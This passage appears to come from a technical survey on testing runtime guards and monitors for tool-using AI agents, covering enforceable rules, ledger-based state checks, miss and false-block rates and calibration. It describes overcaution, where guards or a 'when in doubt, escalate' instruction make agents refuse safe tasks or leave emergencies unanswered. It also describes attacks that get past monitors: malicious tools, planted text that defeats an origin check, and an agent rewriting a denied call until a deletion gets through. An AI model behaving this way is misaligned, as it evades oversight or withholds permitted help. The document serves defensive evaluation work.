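Even when a guard can delay an action, the agent may need the action's real result to continue. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email and then wait for the reply. Likewise, if the plumber's confirmation has to quote the bank's transaction number, the guard cannot hold back the payment, because the number does not exist until the bank executes the transfer.

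Buffering also fails for some rules that look similar. If one confirmation can cover all earlier payments, the guard can release the payments it is holding each time a confirmation arrives. But if every payment needs its own confirmation, the agent can always start a new payment before confirming the last one. Every payment may eventually be confirmed, yet after the first payment there is always at least one still unconfirmed. Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata cannot enforce a rule with this structure, using the example of a program that must close every resource it opens.

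A policy author can often replace such a rule with an enforceable one. Requiring approval before each payment is a safety property. So is allowing at most ten actions between a payment and its confirmation, because the guard can block the eleventh action until the agent confirms the payment. The second rule still doesn't guarantee a confirmation, since the agent may stop before confirming.

### Sorting the assistant's three rules

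The revocation rule and the transfer cap both meet the conditions of Ray's theorem. The guard can record the revocation in one of its fixed states and keep the cap's running totals in its counters.

Ray also proves that a program can determine whether some sequence of actions would break a rule of this type, so a test author can detect a badly written rule that can never be violated. If rules may use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero, no program can do this for every rule, but a guard can still enforce such rules.

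The personal-data rule is also a safety property, because a violation happens at the moment the email goes out. If Π included a correct answer to "does this text contain personal data?", a guard could enforce the rule exactly. In practice a fallible judge has to answer, and its errors cause the guard to miss violations and block permitted emails. The guard can still check the recipient exactly. An email to someone on the approved list never breaks this rule, so blocking one under it is always a mistake. Blocking every email to anyone not on the list would be sound and require no judgement about language, but it would not be transparent.

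### Labelling the rules in a test

These distinctions suggest that a test author should give each rule one of three labels before running any guard:

- **Exactly checkable:** a program can decide every case from information the guard can trust. The target is zero misses and zero false blocks, and a single error reveals a defect.
- **Judgement-dependent:** the rule breaks at a definite moment, but recognising the violation requires interpretation. Some errors are expected, so the test should estimate their rates.
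- **Not enforceable before the commit:** no guard that must decide before the action takes effect can be both sound and transparent. Detecting the violation afterwards is still useful, but a miss is not a fault in the guard.

Combining the results hides these differences. Suppose a test contains 100 violations, and two guards stop the following numbers:

| Type of rule | Violations | Stopped by guard A | Stopped by guard B |
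|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly checkable | 50 | 50 | 35 |
| Judgement-dependent | 30 | 15 | 30 |
| Not enforceable before the commit | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 65 | 65 |

Both guards score 65%. Guard A needs a better judge of language, while guard B has a defect, perhaps in a counter, that ordinary programming can fix. If the last 20 violations are unconfirmed payments, a version of guard A that blocked every payment would score at least 85% and appear to be the best guard. But it would also stop every legitimate payment.

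Most existing benchmarks do not state their rules clearly enough to label them. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 security and safety benchmarks for agents and found that 61% state no requirements for the agent's behaviour. Another 24% give only general goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe" without defining it. In three benchmarks that do state their rules, including τ²-bench, fixed programs could enforce 74% of the requirements. Of these, 95% needed only simple checks, mostly on the arguments of a tool call. One τ²-bench rule forbids the agent from cancelling a flight that the customer has already taken. A program can check this against the booking, but Hong and colleagues found that an agent can break the rule when it appears only in the model's instructions.

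The correct label also depends on what information the guard receives. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded AgentDojo runs through a monitor with five general rules, such as requiring approval before any payment or deletion. These rules are exactly checkable if the record includes approvals, but the AgentDojo recordings contain none, so the monitor flagged every action of a risky type. It raised a flag in 70.1% of successful attacks and 29.3% of ordinary runs. In the banking environment, where legitimate tasks often move money, the figures were 97.4% and 79.2%.

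Recording more history helps only if the attacker cannot forge it. Kekatos and colleagues also tested rules that depend on where a value, such as a payee's name, came from. One planted line of text defeated a simple check of a value's origin in 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying each value to the specific lookup that produced it stopped this attack without reducing detection or flagging more ordinary runs. A test author who labels a rule exactly checkable should also specify which records the guard relies on and who can write to them.

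## Evidence that an action was stopped

The enforcement rate counts flagged violations that never commit, so a tester who wants to measure it needs evidence of what happened outside the agent. Reports on guards often merge four separate facts:

- The agent proposed the forbidden action.
- The guard flagged the action.
- The guard reported that it had blocked the action.
- The effect did not occur.

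Suppose the payments assistant has sent a plumber €300 and €150 today under a daily cap of €500, and it now proposes another €100. The harness's log contains the proposal, and the guard's log contains the flag and the reported block, but only the bank's ledger shows whether the money moved.

| Proposed | Flagged | Block reported | €100 in the ledger | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | yes | The guard missed the violation |
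| yes | yes | no | yes | The guard was in log-only mode, or the harness ignored the flag |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | The block failed or came too late |
| yes | yes | yes | no | The guard stopped the transfer |
| yes | no | no | no | Something else stopped it, such as a lack of funds |
| no | no | no | no | The agent never tried |

No money moves in the last three cases, but the guard is the reason in only one of them. A tester needs the ledger to confirm that no money moved and the other records to determine why.

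*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a guard that checks who authorised an action and where its data came from. The paper distinguishes four things: a tool call, a call that matches the expected tool and recipient, a call that meets the attack's full criterion, and a confirmed effect in the outside world. In one scenario, the attack aimed to divert a message to a different recipient. The log contained a matching call, but it was addressed to the recipient the user had intended. A scorer that looked only for the expected call would have counted the attack as a success.

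### Blocks that come too late

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) compared defences for coding agents. One of its attacks gives the agent a tool that checks patches but also silently deletes a system file that holds group passwords. One defence, AgentSentinel, monitors events on the machine. After each relevant event, it asks a language model whether the event was safe, and kills the responsible process if it was not. AgentSentinel correctly flagged the deletion and killed the process, but the file was already gone.

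Of 340 attacks, 24 took full effect even though AgentSentinel killed the process, and another 37 took partial effect. In some of the partial cases, stolen data reached the attacker's server with part of it cut off. A scorer that counted killed processes would have recorded all 61 as successful blocks.

A guard can also block a call and still not prevent the harm. In a mailbox task from the AGATE study, the guard denied a call, the agent rewrote the arguments, and a call to the permanent-deletion tool then got through. The tool was simulated, so no mail was lost, but the guard's log contained a real denial for a run where the attack reached its target.

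### A state check, step by step

A state check avoids these errors because it inspects the environment itself. For the transfer cap, a tester could proceed as follows:

1. Reset a simulated bank so that its ledger for the day contains only the €300 and €150 transfers.
2. Before any run, write the violation as a program that adds up the committed transfers to each recipient on each day and reports any total above €500.
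3. Run the attack with the guard in log-only mode. The €100 transfer should appear in the ledger and the program should report it. If it doesn't, either the attack or the check is broken, and a later result of zero would mean nothing.
4. Reset the bank, turn on the guard's power to block, and repeat the run.
5. Wait for the bank to finish any pending transfers, then read the ledger directly. The agent's final message and the guard's log are not substitutes.
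6. Run the program from step 2 again, along with a second one that checks whether the permitted payments went through.

The program should read the list of transactions, not just the closing balance. If the agent sends €100 and the plumber returns it, the balance is unchanged even though the agent broke the cap. The check also works whichever route the agent takes, because it looks for the transfer itself, not a call to the transfer tool.

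### Studies that check effects

Joos and Pradel created 340 attacks by combining 85 attack goals with four ways of delivering them: an injected instruction, a malicious tool, a script planted on the machine, and hidden repository code that runs during ordinary work. Each attack accompanied a normal bug-fixing task, and they also ran 85 of these tasks with no attack. A program then checked for the expected effect, such as a modified file or a request arriving at a test server used in place of the attacker's.

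Their own guard, AgentBouncer, intercepts system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start a process or connect to a network. It decides on each request before the operating system carries it out. Fixed rules and stored decisions settle most cases, and a language model settles the rest.

Without a guard, 338 of the 340 attacks succeeded (99.4%). With AgentBouncer, 36 did (10.6%), although the agent still launched the malicious code in 98.5% of instances. Counting attempts would therefore have shown almost no benefit. The high number of attempts also rules out greater caution by the agent as the explanation. In runs without an attack, the agent solved 72.9% of its tasks with the guard and 71.5% without it.

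Most of the 36 successful attacks did something whose harm is debatable, such as reading a possibly sensitive file without sending it anywhere. One read a system setting that shows only how much memory is reserved for a backup kernel. The success rate therefore depends partly on what the testers chose to list as an effect.

Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane, their guard in the operating system's kernel, on 361 office and personal-assistant tasks from a benchmark called OpenAgentSafety. Each task asks for something that requires a harmful side effect, such as leaking credentials or falsifying financial records. A language model wrote a policy for each task from its description alone, and a separate evaluator scored the final state of the workspace. (A different experiment in the same paper relied on an adjudicator.)

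Without ActPlane, 106 tasks ended unsafely. ActPlane stopped the harmful operation before it finished in 78 of them (74%). In the other 28, no rule fired and the agent completed the unsafe action. On these 106 tasks, d was therefore 0.74 and e was 1, so better rules or wider monitoring would help, but a more forceful way of stopping actions would not. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had ended safely without it.

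The comparison assumes that an agent that behaved unsafely without the guard would have done so again in another unguarded run. Language models' outputs vary from run to run, so some of the 106 tasks might have ended safely on a second attempt. Repeating the unguarded runs would show how many.

In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) tested a guard that tracks who may read each piece of data and how far the agent can trust it. Fixed programs, with no adjudicator, scored each run by checking for changed records and delivered messages. They also ran after crashes and timeouts, so they counted an unsafe effect even if the run later failed, but they did not count blocked proposals. With the guard active, no attack succeeded in 1,320 episodes across two benchmarks.

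A zero like this is informative only if the attacks work without a guard. In the two benchmarks' control runs, attacks succeeded 40.0% to 69.2% of the time on AgentThreatBench when the prompt encouraged the agent to follow embedded instructions, and 30.0% to 39.5% of the time on Bench-Corp. Kravchenko and colleagues left out AgentDojo because one of their models, GPT-5.6 Luna, followed none of that benchmark's injections in 160 unguarded episodes, so even a guard that did nothing would have scored zero with that model.

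The 1,320 episodes are also weaker evidence than 1,320 independent tests would be, because they repeat only 44 task designs with different models and prompts. With zero successes, the 95% confidence upper limit on the true attack success rate is about 0.2% if all the episodes are independent, but about 7% if each design counts as one observation. Kravchenko and colleagues also designed Bench-Corp around the mechanisms in their own guard, so AgentThreatBench, which came with its own tasks and scorers, is the more independent test.

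*SentryBench* (Yusuf, Aditi and Mazed, 2026) uses a simpler record, a ledger of tool calls. Its agents work for emergency services and can send public alerts, dispatch responders and look up citizens' records. All the tools are mock-ups, and a program scores each episode from the ledger. The scoring is exact and repeatable, but the ledger shows only that a call got past the guard, not that a real dispatch system would have accepted it and sent an ambulance.

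### Comparing the guard's log with the kernel's

In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026) check the claims in a guard's log against what the operating-system kernel recorded. A guard can check only the actions that pass through the point where it is installed, so the method also measures how many of an agent's actions pass through that point.

The harness replays a fixed list of 15 actions with no language model involved, so every run attempts the same things. Before the measurement starts, the guard has to refuse one forbidden action and log the refusal. Without this step, a guard that had not finished starting up would look like one that the agent had bypassed. After the run, a program matches the guard's decisions to the kernel's records and puts each action in one of three main classes:

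- **Checked:** the guard decided to allow or deny the action. A denial counts as confirmed only if the kernel's records contain no trace of the action.
- **Bypassed:** the action took effect and the guard made no decision about it.
- **Prevented:** something outside the guard's policy, such as a network rule, stopped the action.

If the records do not settle what happened, the program labels the action indeterminate.

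With ActPlane as the guard, six actions were checked and allowed, one was checked and denied, and eight bypassed it. This doesn't contradict ActPlane's 74% on the OpenAgentSafety tasks, because the 15 actions represent different ways an agent can act, not a sample of typical harmful behaviour. Toyoda and colleagues also warn that "checked" does not mean the guard decided correctly, and that one confirmed denial is little evidence of how well a guard enforces its policy.

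### When something else stops the action

In another of their deployments, a network rule prevented two of the 15 actions without any decision by the guard. Crediting the guard for such cases can badly distort its score. Suppose the payments assistant attempts 100 forbidden transfers. The guard blocks 40 and allows 60. The bank rejects 30 of those 60 because the account is short of money, and the other 30 commit.

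Because 70 of the 100 transfers never took effect, a report based only on the ledger would credit the guard with stopping 70%. The guard itself stopped 40%, and 60 transfers would have committed if the account had been well funded. Both the guard's 40% and the deployment's overall 70% are worth reporting.

The 30 rejected transfers count as misses because the guard had already allowed them. If another control stops an action before it reaches the guard, the guard has made no decision. Testers should leave those cases out of the guard's score and report their number separately.

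When Yusuf and colleagues tested GPT-5, the cloud provider's content filter rejected 11 to 15 prompts in each condition before the model ran. The reported attack success rate of 0% is therefore based on as few as 12 episodes, and zero successes in 12 are compatible with a true rate of up to 22%. The rate was also 0% with no defence, so the GPT-5 results cannot show that the guard stopped anything. The filter also blocked some genuine emergencies. Without a defence, no help went out in 62.5% of the urgent cases that ran, or 66.7% when the filtered cases are included.

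Sometimes an attack fails because it never reaches the agent. In the AGATE study, calls matching the attack's expected tool and recipient appeared in all 12 business scenarios on a harness that could only flag, but in just 2 of 12 on a harness that could block. In those rounds, however, only the flag-only harness had received the instruction that carried the scenario's content into the agent's context, so Zhang and colleagues do not present the difference as a benefit of blocking.

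A guard can also prevent an attack by halting the whole task. Joos and Pradel tested Llama Guard, a safety classifier, on every tool call. One configuration held attack success to 11.5%, almost as low as AgentBouncer did, but it also refused most ordinary calls, and the agent solved only 1.2% of its tasks without an attack. In the patch-checking example, it refused 31 of 39 harmless calls, and the agent never got far enough to use the malicious tool.

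### When guard and scorer share the same rules

A guard's score is also guaranteed in advance if the guard and the scorer use the same code to check for rule violations. The guard rejects every call that the code flags, so the scorer always counts zero violations.

Hong and colleagues wrote program checks for the enforceable rules in their three benchmarks, which cover airline customer service, in-car voice assistants and medical records. In the unguarded runs, the checks only logged violations. Between 20% and 78% of these runs contained at least one violation, with the highest figure on medical tasks in which the user tried to manipulate the agent. In the guarded runs, the same checks rejected the violating calls. Hong and colleagues list 0% violations for the guarded runs "by construction" and did not measure the rate.

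The unguarded figures are real measurements, but they are slightly uncertain because some checks need information that ordinary tool calls do not include, such as the customer's identity. When this happened, the researchers paused the run and had the model repeat the call with the missing information. If the model could not supply it, they counted the run as unsafe, and if they could not reproduce the call, they counted the run as unknown. With GPT-5 on the airline tasks, 20% of runs were unsafe and another 10% were unknown.

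The 0% violation rate with the guard is deduced, which makes it a stronger guarantee than a low measured rate. Like the earlier proofs about monitors, it holds only if the code expresses each rule correctly and every call passes through it. The test doesn't check either assumption. Suppose the cap applies to each person, but a programmer makes the guard add up transfers by account number. The plumber has two accounts, and the assistant sends €300 to each. A scorer that uses the same code finds no violation, but a state check that matches accounts to names finds that the plumber received €600.

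A second program would probably expose an error like this if it were written from the policy text by someone who had not seen the guard's code. The state checks in AgentBouncer's evaluation are independent in this sense, because they look for files and network requests rather than use the guard's verdicts.

Two other results from Hong and colleagues do not follow by construction. On CAR-bench, the in-car benchmark, the agent's task success rose from 0.59 to 0.72 with the guard, so the guard did not reach zero violations by blocking everything. CAR-bench's own policy score, which relies partly on an adjudicator, also rose, from 0.83 to 0.97. The missing 0.03 could come from the one rule in 18 that the checks could not enforce, a mistake by the adjudicator, or a fault in the guard, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

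SentryBench has a milder form of the problem. When its guard refers a suspicious call to a human, the scorer records the attack as contained, whatever the human would have decided. The benchmark's accompanying theorem, that every successful attack must have escaped the guard's detector, depends on this scoring rule.

### What state checks miss

Some harms consist of text. Of the 28 unsafe tasks that ActPlane failed to stop, some ended in a harmful chat message and others in a file with harmful contents. For the personal-data rule, a state check can confirm who received an email and search it for data the tester planted, but it is not a reliable way to judge the rest of the text. Testers usually use an adjudicator for such cases.

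Other effects appear only after the check has run. Joos and Pradel give the example of code that does nothing during the agent's run but takes effect when an automated build executes it later. The payments assistant could schedule a forbidden transfer for the next morning, and the ledger would look unchanged in a check made right after the run. A tester can reduce this risk by inspecting the queue of scheduled jobs or by moving the simulated clock forward before reading the ledger, but the second method requires deciding how far forward is enough.

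A state check can also detect only what its instruments record. Reading a file changes nothing on the disk, so the check can detect it only from a record of file access. Kernel records contain no message contents, as Toyoda and colleagues point out, so they could show that the assistant connected to the bank but not whether it sent €50 or €5,000. In the remaining group of ActPlane's 28 failures, the harm happened inside a separate service, such as a database, that the guard's sensors did not cover. The evaluator found these cases only because it inspected the service itself.

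Even a record of completed actions can be wrong if it depends on outside replies. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge that their guard's log omits an action that succeeds but returns an uncertain status. Suppose the assistant has already sent the plumber €300 and now sends €150, but the connection drops before the bank's confirmation arrives. The guard's running total stays at €300. When the assistant tries again, the guard allows the payment because it calculates a total of €450. After the retry, the bank has paid out €600. A state check that reads the guard's log would pass this run, but one that reads the bank's ledger would fail it. Kravchenko and colleagues recommend reconciling the two records or giving each request a unique key so that the service carries it out only once.

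## Scoring misses and wrongful blocks

A state check can confirm that no forbidden payment reached the bank, but a guard can pass that check by stopping every payment. Suppose 40 of 100 attacks on the payments assistant succeed without a guard. One guard denies every tool call. Another allows tool calls but adds a warning to the agent's instructions that makes it decline every task. Both reduce the attack success rate from 40% to 0%, the best possible score, but make the assistant useless.

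Some real guards come close to this. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tested guards on a simulated household robot. With RoboSafe, which checks each action just before the robot takes it, 5.75% of attacks caused the intended harm, the lowest rate among twelve configurations. But RoboSafe also intercepted 91% of safe instructions, and the robot completed 11.33% of its safe tasks, compared with 64.77% without a guard.

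Yusuf and colleagues included a defence in SentryBench, their emergency-services benchmark, that only tells the agent to escalate instead of acting when in doubt. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it reduced attack success from 3.7% to 0%. But the agent then acted on none of the genuine emergencies, whereas without the defence it had failed to act on 44.4% of them. The percentages suggest that this test had only nine emergencies, so the size of the change is uncertain, but attack success alone would not have shown it at all. Runs in which the agent crashes or does nothing can inflate a guard's score in the same way.

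### Four outcomes

A test therefore has to count what happens to permitted actions as well as violating ones. This gives four possible outcomes:

| | Stopped | Committed |
|---|---|---|
| **Violating action** | Correct block (share of violating actions: 1 − miss rate) | Miss (share of violating actions: miss rate) |
| **Permitted action** | False block (share of permitted actions: false-block rate) | Correct pass (share of permitted actions: 1 − false-block rate) |

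In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) filled in such a table for auto mode, a Claude Code setting in which a classifier approves or denies actions in place of the user. They wrote 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cancelling "my stale job" when similar jobs belonged to other people. For each request, fixed rules determined which targets the user had authorised. A language model labelled the agent's actions by comparing them with those targets, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44.

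| | Stopped | Committed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Violating actions** | 27 | 115 | 142 |
| **Permitted actions** | 22 | 89 | 111 |

The miss rate is 115/142, or 81.0%, and the false-block rate is 22/111, or 19.8%. Of the 49 blocks, 22 (45%) were false.

These rates depend on which actions the tester includes. Auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without consulting the classifier, and 93 of the 253 actions were such edits. Some of them had the same effect as a forbidden command because they changed files that recorded the state of jobs or stored data. Counting only the 160 actions that the classifier examined measures the classifier rather than the protection a user gets from auto mode. It lowers the miss rate from 81.0% to 70.3% and raises the false-block rate to 31.9%.

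Labels for whole episodes are less precise than labels for individual actions. *TACT-Bench* (2026) compares two guards by the share of state-changing calls they block in attack episodes and in benign ones. Depending on the model, Policy-Guard blocked 20.7% to 57.5% of these calls in attack episodes and 18.4% to 38.3% in benign ones. Tool-Guard blocked 5.0% to 25.0% in attack episodes and 0.0% to 5.9% in benign ones. Policy-Guard interferes more with ordinary work, but these are not exact miss and false-block rates, because attack episodes can include permitted calls and agents sometimes broke the policy in benign episodes.

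### Operating points

Many guards calculate a score for each action and flag the action if its score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks. Each threshold produces a miss rate and a false-block rate, and this pair is called an operating point. Plotting these points for all thresholds gives the guard's trade-off curve, which statisticians call a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

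Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen violating action scores higher than a randomly chosen permitted one, with ties counting half. An area of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. However, guards with the same area can perform very differently at the threshold an operator needs. Consider two:

- **Guard A** gives 60% of violations a higher score than any permitted action. It cannot tell the other 40% apart from permitted actions.
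- **Guard B** gives 60% of permitted actions a lower score than any violation. It cannot tell the other 40% apart from violations.

Both guards have an area under the curve of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. At a 5% miss rate, guard A blocks 87.5% of permitted actions, while guard B blocks 38%. If the operator allows no false blocks, guard A still stops 60% of violations, but guard B stops none.

Ray writes roc(β) for the lowest false-block rate that any decision rule can achieve with a miss rate of at most β, given the information available to the guard. A classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, identifies the best rule. The guard should block an action when the ratio

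- P(information | action is violating) / P(information | action is permitted)

is above a threshold, and decide at random in borderline cases if necessary. No combination of judges that use the same information can do better. The result applies to a single decision, and assumes that the guard does not affect which actions the agent proposes. A requirement for a guard can then take a form such as roc(0.05) ≤ 0.10, meaning at most 10% false blocks at a miss rate of 5%. An area cannot show whether a guard meets this requirement.

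Better information can improve a judge's whole trade-off curve between misses and wrongful blocks. Ray built 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In each pair, the instruction for one call came from the user, and the instruction for the other, unauthorised call came from a tool's output. A judge that sees only the call cannot beat chance on these pairs. When judges could also see the instruction's source, a 3-billion-parameter judge gave the unauthorised call the higher score in 56.1% of pairs, and a 7-billion-parameter judge did so in 96.7%.

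### Ray's test of 23 judges

Ray also scored 23 judges on 132 items from AgentDojo: 97 user tasks, which a judge should allow, and 35 attacker goals, which it should flag. The areas ranged from 0.660 to 0.858. After correcting for multiple comparisons, Ray found no judge reliably better than Gemma-2-9B, which had an area of 0.813. The judges may still differ, because the typical comparison could detect only a difference of about 0.10 or more.

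For each judge, Ray then used half of the items to choose a threshold that should keep the miss rate below a target, and tested it on the other half. Ray repeated this over 500 random splits. With a target of 5%, every judge blocked everything. With a target of 10%, Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the attacker goals but blocked 78% of the permitted items. With a target of 20%, it missed 13.8%, but the upper confidence limit was 26.4%, so it may not have met the target.

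The small number of attacker goals probably explains the 5% result. Ray used conformal risk control, a method that allows for luck in the calibration sample by adding one imaginary miss. In its standard form, if a judge misses k of n violating examples, the threshold is acceptable only when

- (k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target

Half of 35 is 17 or 18, so even a judge with no misses gets at least 1/19, or 5.3%. For any target below that, a perfect judge would also have had to block everything. A single miss gives at least 2/19, or 10.5%, so to meet a 10% target the threshold has to catch every attacker goal in the calibration half. The most innocent-looking goal therefore determines how many user tasks the judge blocks. A 5% target requires at least 19 violating examples for calibration, and a 1% target requires 99.

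The items were also instruction strings, not tool calls. They lacked the arguments and history a guard would normally see, so the results do not predict how often the same judges would block an agent's permitted calls.

### From one action to a whole run

A low miss rate per action can still mean a high risk over a long run. If every one of H steps is a violation, and the guard misses each independently with probability β, the chance that at least one gets through is

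- 1 − (1 − β)^H

With a 5% miss rate and 20 violating steps, the chance of missing at least one violation is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Most agents do not attempt a violation at every step. If each step is a violation with probability q, the chance becomes 1 − (1 − qβ)^H, where β is the miss rate and H is the number of steps. With q at 10%, the chance over the same 20 steps is about 10%.

If all 20 steps are violations, limiting the risk to 5% requires a miss rate of about 0.26% per step. Ray's simplest guarantee divides the allowed risk by the number of steps, which gives 0.25% here. By the standard formula, calibrating a threshold to that level takes at least 399 violating examples. Ray points out that calibrating on the outcomes of whole runs avoids the division, although the tester then needs many complete runs.

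The assumption of independence is often wrong. If an agent proposes the same forbidden transfer 20 times and the guard always returns the same result for the same input, either all of the transfers get through or none do. The risk over the run is then 5%, the same as for a single attempt.

### Pairing violations with permitted actions

A false-block rate is only informative if the permitted actions are hard to distinguish from violations. *StepGuard* (2026) analyzes 307 examples that its guard wrongly flagged. In 43.6% of them, the agent was making legitimate use of a sensitive tool. In another 25.7%, the context was suspicious but the agent had handled it safely. A test whose permitted actions are mostly file searches and weather reports would find few of these errors.

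One solution is to give every violation a permitted counterpart that looks almost the same. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 dangerous coding tasks, each with a safe twin. The user's request and the command are identical in both, but in the dangerous version the program that the command runs also deletes or overwrites a protected file. Any block of the command in the safe twin is therefore a false block.

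The safety classifier Qwen3Guard had a false-block rate of 0% only because it blocked none of the commands, whether harmful or safe. Another guard, TS-Guard, blocked 8.8% of the harmful commands and 8.8% of their safe twins, so it was no more likely to block a harmful command than a safe one. A general language model that read the full conversation blocked 61.8% of the safe twins.

Wu and colleagues' own system, Caper, runs the command in an isolated container, reports the effects to the same language model, and restores the earlier state if the model rejects them. Caper blocked 84.3% of the harmful commands and 1.0% of the twins. Asking the model to predict the effects instead reduced harm but left the false-block rate at 61.8%.

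Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, used pairs to study changes that happen after an agent has read a record but before it acts. Suppose an agent reads that a data snapshot has passed validation and proposes to put it into use. If the validation result then changes to "failed", the action is no longer safe. If an audit entry is updated instead, the action is as safe as before. Their benchmark, ShiftGuard, includes both kinds of change for 16 operations, which they also ran on a real database. They compared three kinds of guard:

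| The guard blocks the write if | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes that led to a block | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything in the system has changed | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| The record's version number has changed | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| The conditions for the action no longer hold | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

Each guard made 3,520 decisions, 1,600 of them after a harmless change. Without a guard, 45.5% of the decisions led to an unsafe write. All three guards would have scored perfectly on a test with only dangerous changes.

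The third guard's perfect result depends on having a complete list of conditions to check. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that the list did not cover, such as deleting a file that another job had just started to use. The third guard let all five through, while the other two guards each blocked three. A guard that blocks on any change is less precise, but it can stop some violations that nobody thought to describe.

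### Combining errors into one score

Often neither of two guards is better on both rates. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 calls, 20 of them violations. A strict guard misses 2 violations and wrongly blocks 49 permitted calls. A lenient guard misses 6 and wrongly blocks 5. If a miss costs c times as much as a false block, the total costs are:

- strict guard: 2c + 49
- lenient guard: 6c + 5

The strict guard is better if c is above 11. For a payments assistant, c might be in the thousands, while for an agent that tidies a backed-up folder, it might be below 1. If a report gives the counts, readers can apply their own value of c.

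SentryBench builds the costs into its score. For each of N scenarios, let u be 1 if the agent fails to take a necessary action and 0 otherwise, and let o be 1 if it takes a forbidden action and 0 otherwise. The average harm is

- H = (1/N) × Σ (c_FN × u + c_FP × o)

where c_FN is the cost of missing a real emergency and c_FP is the cost of an unwarranted action. Yusuf and colleagues call a missed emergency a false negative because they are scoring the agent's response to it. If the agent tried to send help and a guard stopped it, the guard made a false block.

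By this measure, the instruction not to act when in doubt was the worst option for all three models. It raised average harm from 1.00 to 1.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 1.00 to 1.60 for GPT-5. Yusuf and colleagues prove that extra caution increases harm whenever the newly missed emergencies add more harm than the prevented attacks would have caused. The proof only adds up harms, so whether caution is harmful in practice depends on the assigned costs and the mix of scenarios. They leave calibrating the costs with a panel and testing other cost ratios to future work. Every successful attack in their results suppressed a response to an emergency, and no agent overreacted to an ambiguous report, so the choice of c_FP had little or no effect on the scores.

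Wang and colleagues' leaderboard for robot guards gives equal weight to five measures: two for attacks, two for safe tasks and one for speed. RoboSafe comes last despite allowing the least harm. A version of Llama Guard that reads only the text of the instruction comes first, although it lets 20.1% of attacks cause harm. A different weighting could reverse their order.

The two attack measures are more informative when reported separately. The bypass rate is the share of unsafe episodes in which the guard never intervenes, and the hazard success rate is the share in which the harm occurs in the simulator. With RoboGuard, the bypass rate was 82.05%, but the hazard success rate was 23.85%, about half of the 47.74% without a guard. Wang and colleagues credit RoboGuard's ability to send a rejected plan back to the robot for revision.

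That explanation cannot be complete. By their definition, RoboGuard intervened in only 17.95% of episodes, so its interventions can account for at most 17.95 points of the 23.89-percentage-point drop in harm. Either something else also reduced harm, such as random variation between runs, or the scorer counted some successfully revised plans as bypasses.

### Escalations, rewrites and late blocks

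Some outcomes do not fit the four cells. A guard may refer an action to a human, as in SentryBench, but the human may then approve it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research vendor replaced one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. They were working in a test environment, and people might be more careful with their own projects. Still, if reviewers refused at that rate, about 86 of every 100 escalated violations would take effect. Escalation also delays permitted actions until a human answers.

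A guard can also return an explanation and let the agent try again. The guard in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) can pass a call, block it or provide corrective feedback. If the agent uses up its retries, the guard blocks the call permanently and alerts a human. Scoring only the first verdict would not show whether the agent eventually completed the task. Feedback may also reduce the effect of blocking on task completion. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), agents completed 72.7% of τ²-bench tasks without a guard, 70.9% when the guard explained its blocks and 68.9% when it denied calls without explanation. Only the drop to 68.9% was statistically significant.

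Rewriting an action can prevent a violation and still leave the user's task unfinished. If the assistant has already sent the plumber €450 under a cap of €500, a guard could reduce a further transfer of €100 to €50. The total stays within the cap, but the plumber is still owed €50. Ray's measure of lost utility counts a guard's change to a permitted action the same as a block.

It also matters whether the agent finishes the task or only avoids causing harm. On SABER, a benchmark of coding tasks that can go wrong in specific ways, Wu and colleagues report rates of harmful outcomes, safe completions and safe refusals, in which the agent declines or pauses before any harm occurs. Compared with no guard, Caper reduced harmful outcomes from 19.7% to 6.7%, but safe completions also fell, from 57.4% to 48.6%, while safe refusals rose from 9.1% to 19.1%. The combined rate of safe outcomes, which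 would be 100% for an agent that declined every task, hardly changed, going from 66.6% to 67.8%.

Finally, a guard may intervene after some of the harm has happened. Against an attack method called POEX, RoboSafe had a bypass rate of 4.01% and a hazard success rate of 4.35%, so in at least one episode the guard intervened and the harm still occurred. If the harm can be measured, the tester should record how much occurred. For example, if an attack splits €1,000 into ten equal transfers and the guard stops the fourth, the attacker has already taken €300, and recording only "blocked" would omit that loss.

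### Published error rates for coding agents

In 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI published error rates for guards in their coding agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage classifier. A fast filter that leans towards blocking examines each action, and a slower stage reconsiders whatever the filter flags. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs most commands in a sandbox and asks for permission to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains how a separate agent can review these requests in the user's place.

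| Guard | Violating actions tested | Missed | Permitted actions tested | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, fast filter only | 52 real actions that exceeded the user's authority | 6.6% | 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% |
| Claude Code, both stages | The same 52 | 17% | The same 10,000 | 0.4% |
| Claude Code, both stages | 1,000 generated attempts to leak data | 5.7% | The same 10,000 | 0.4% |
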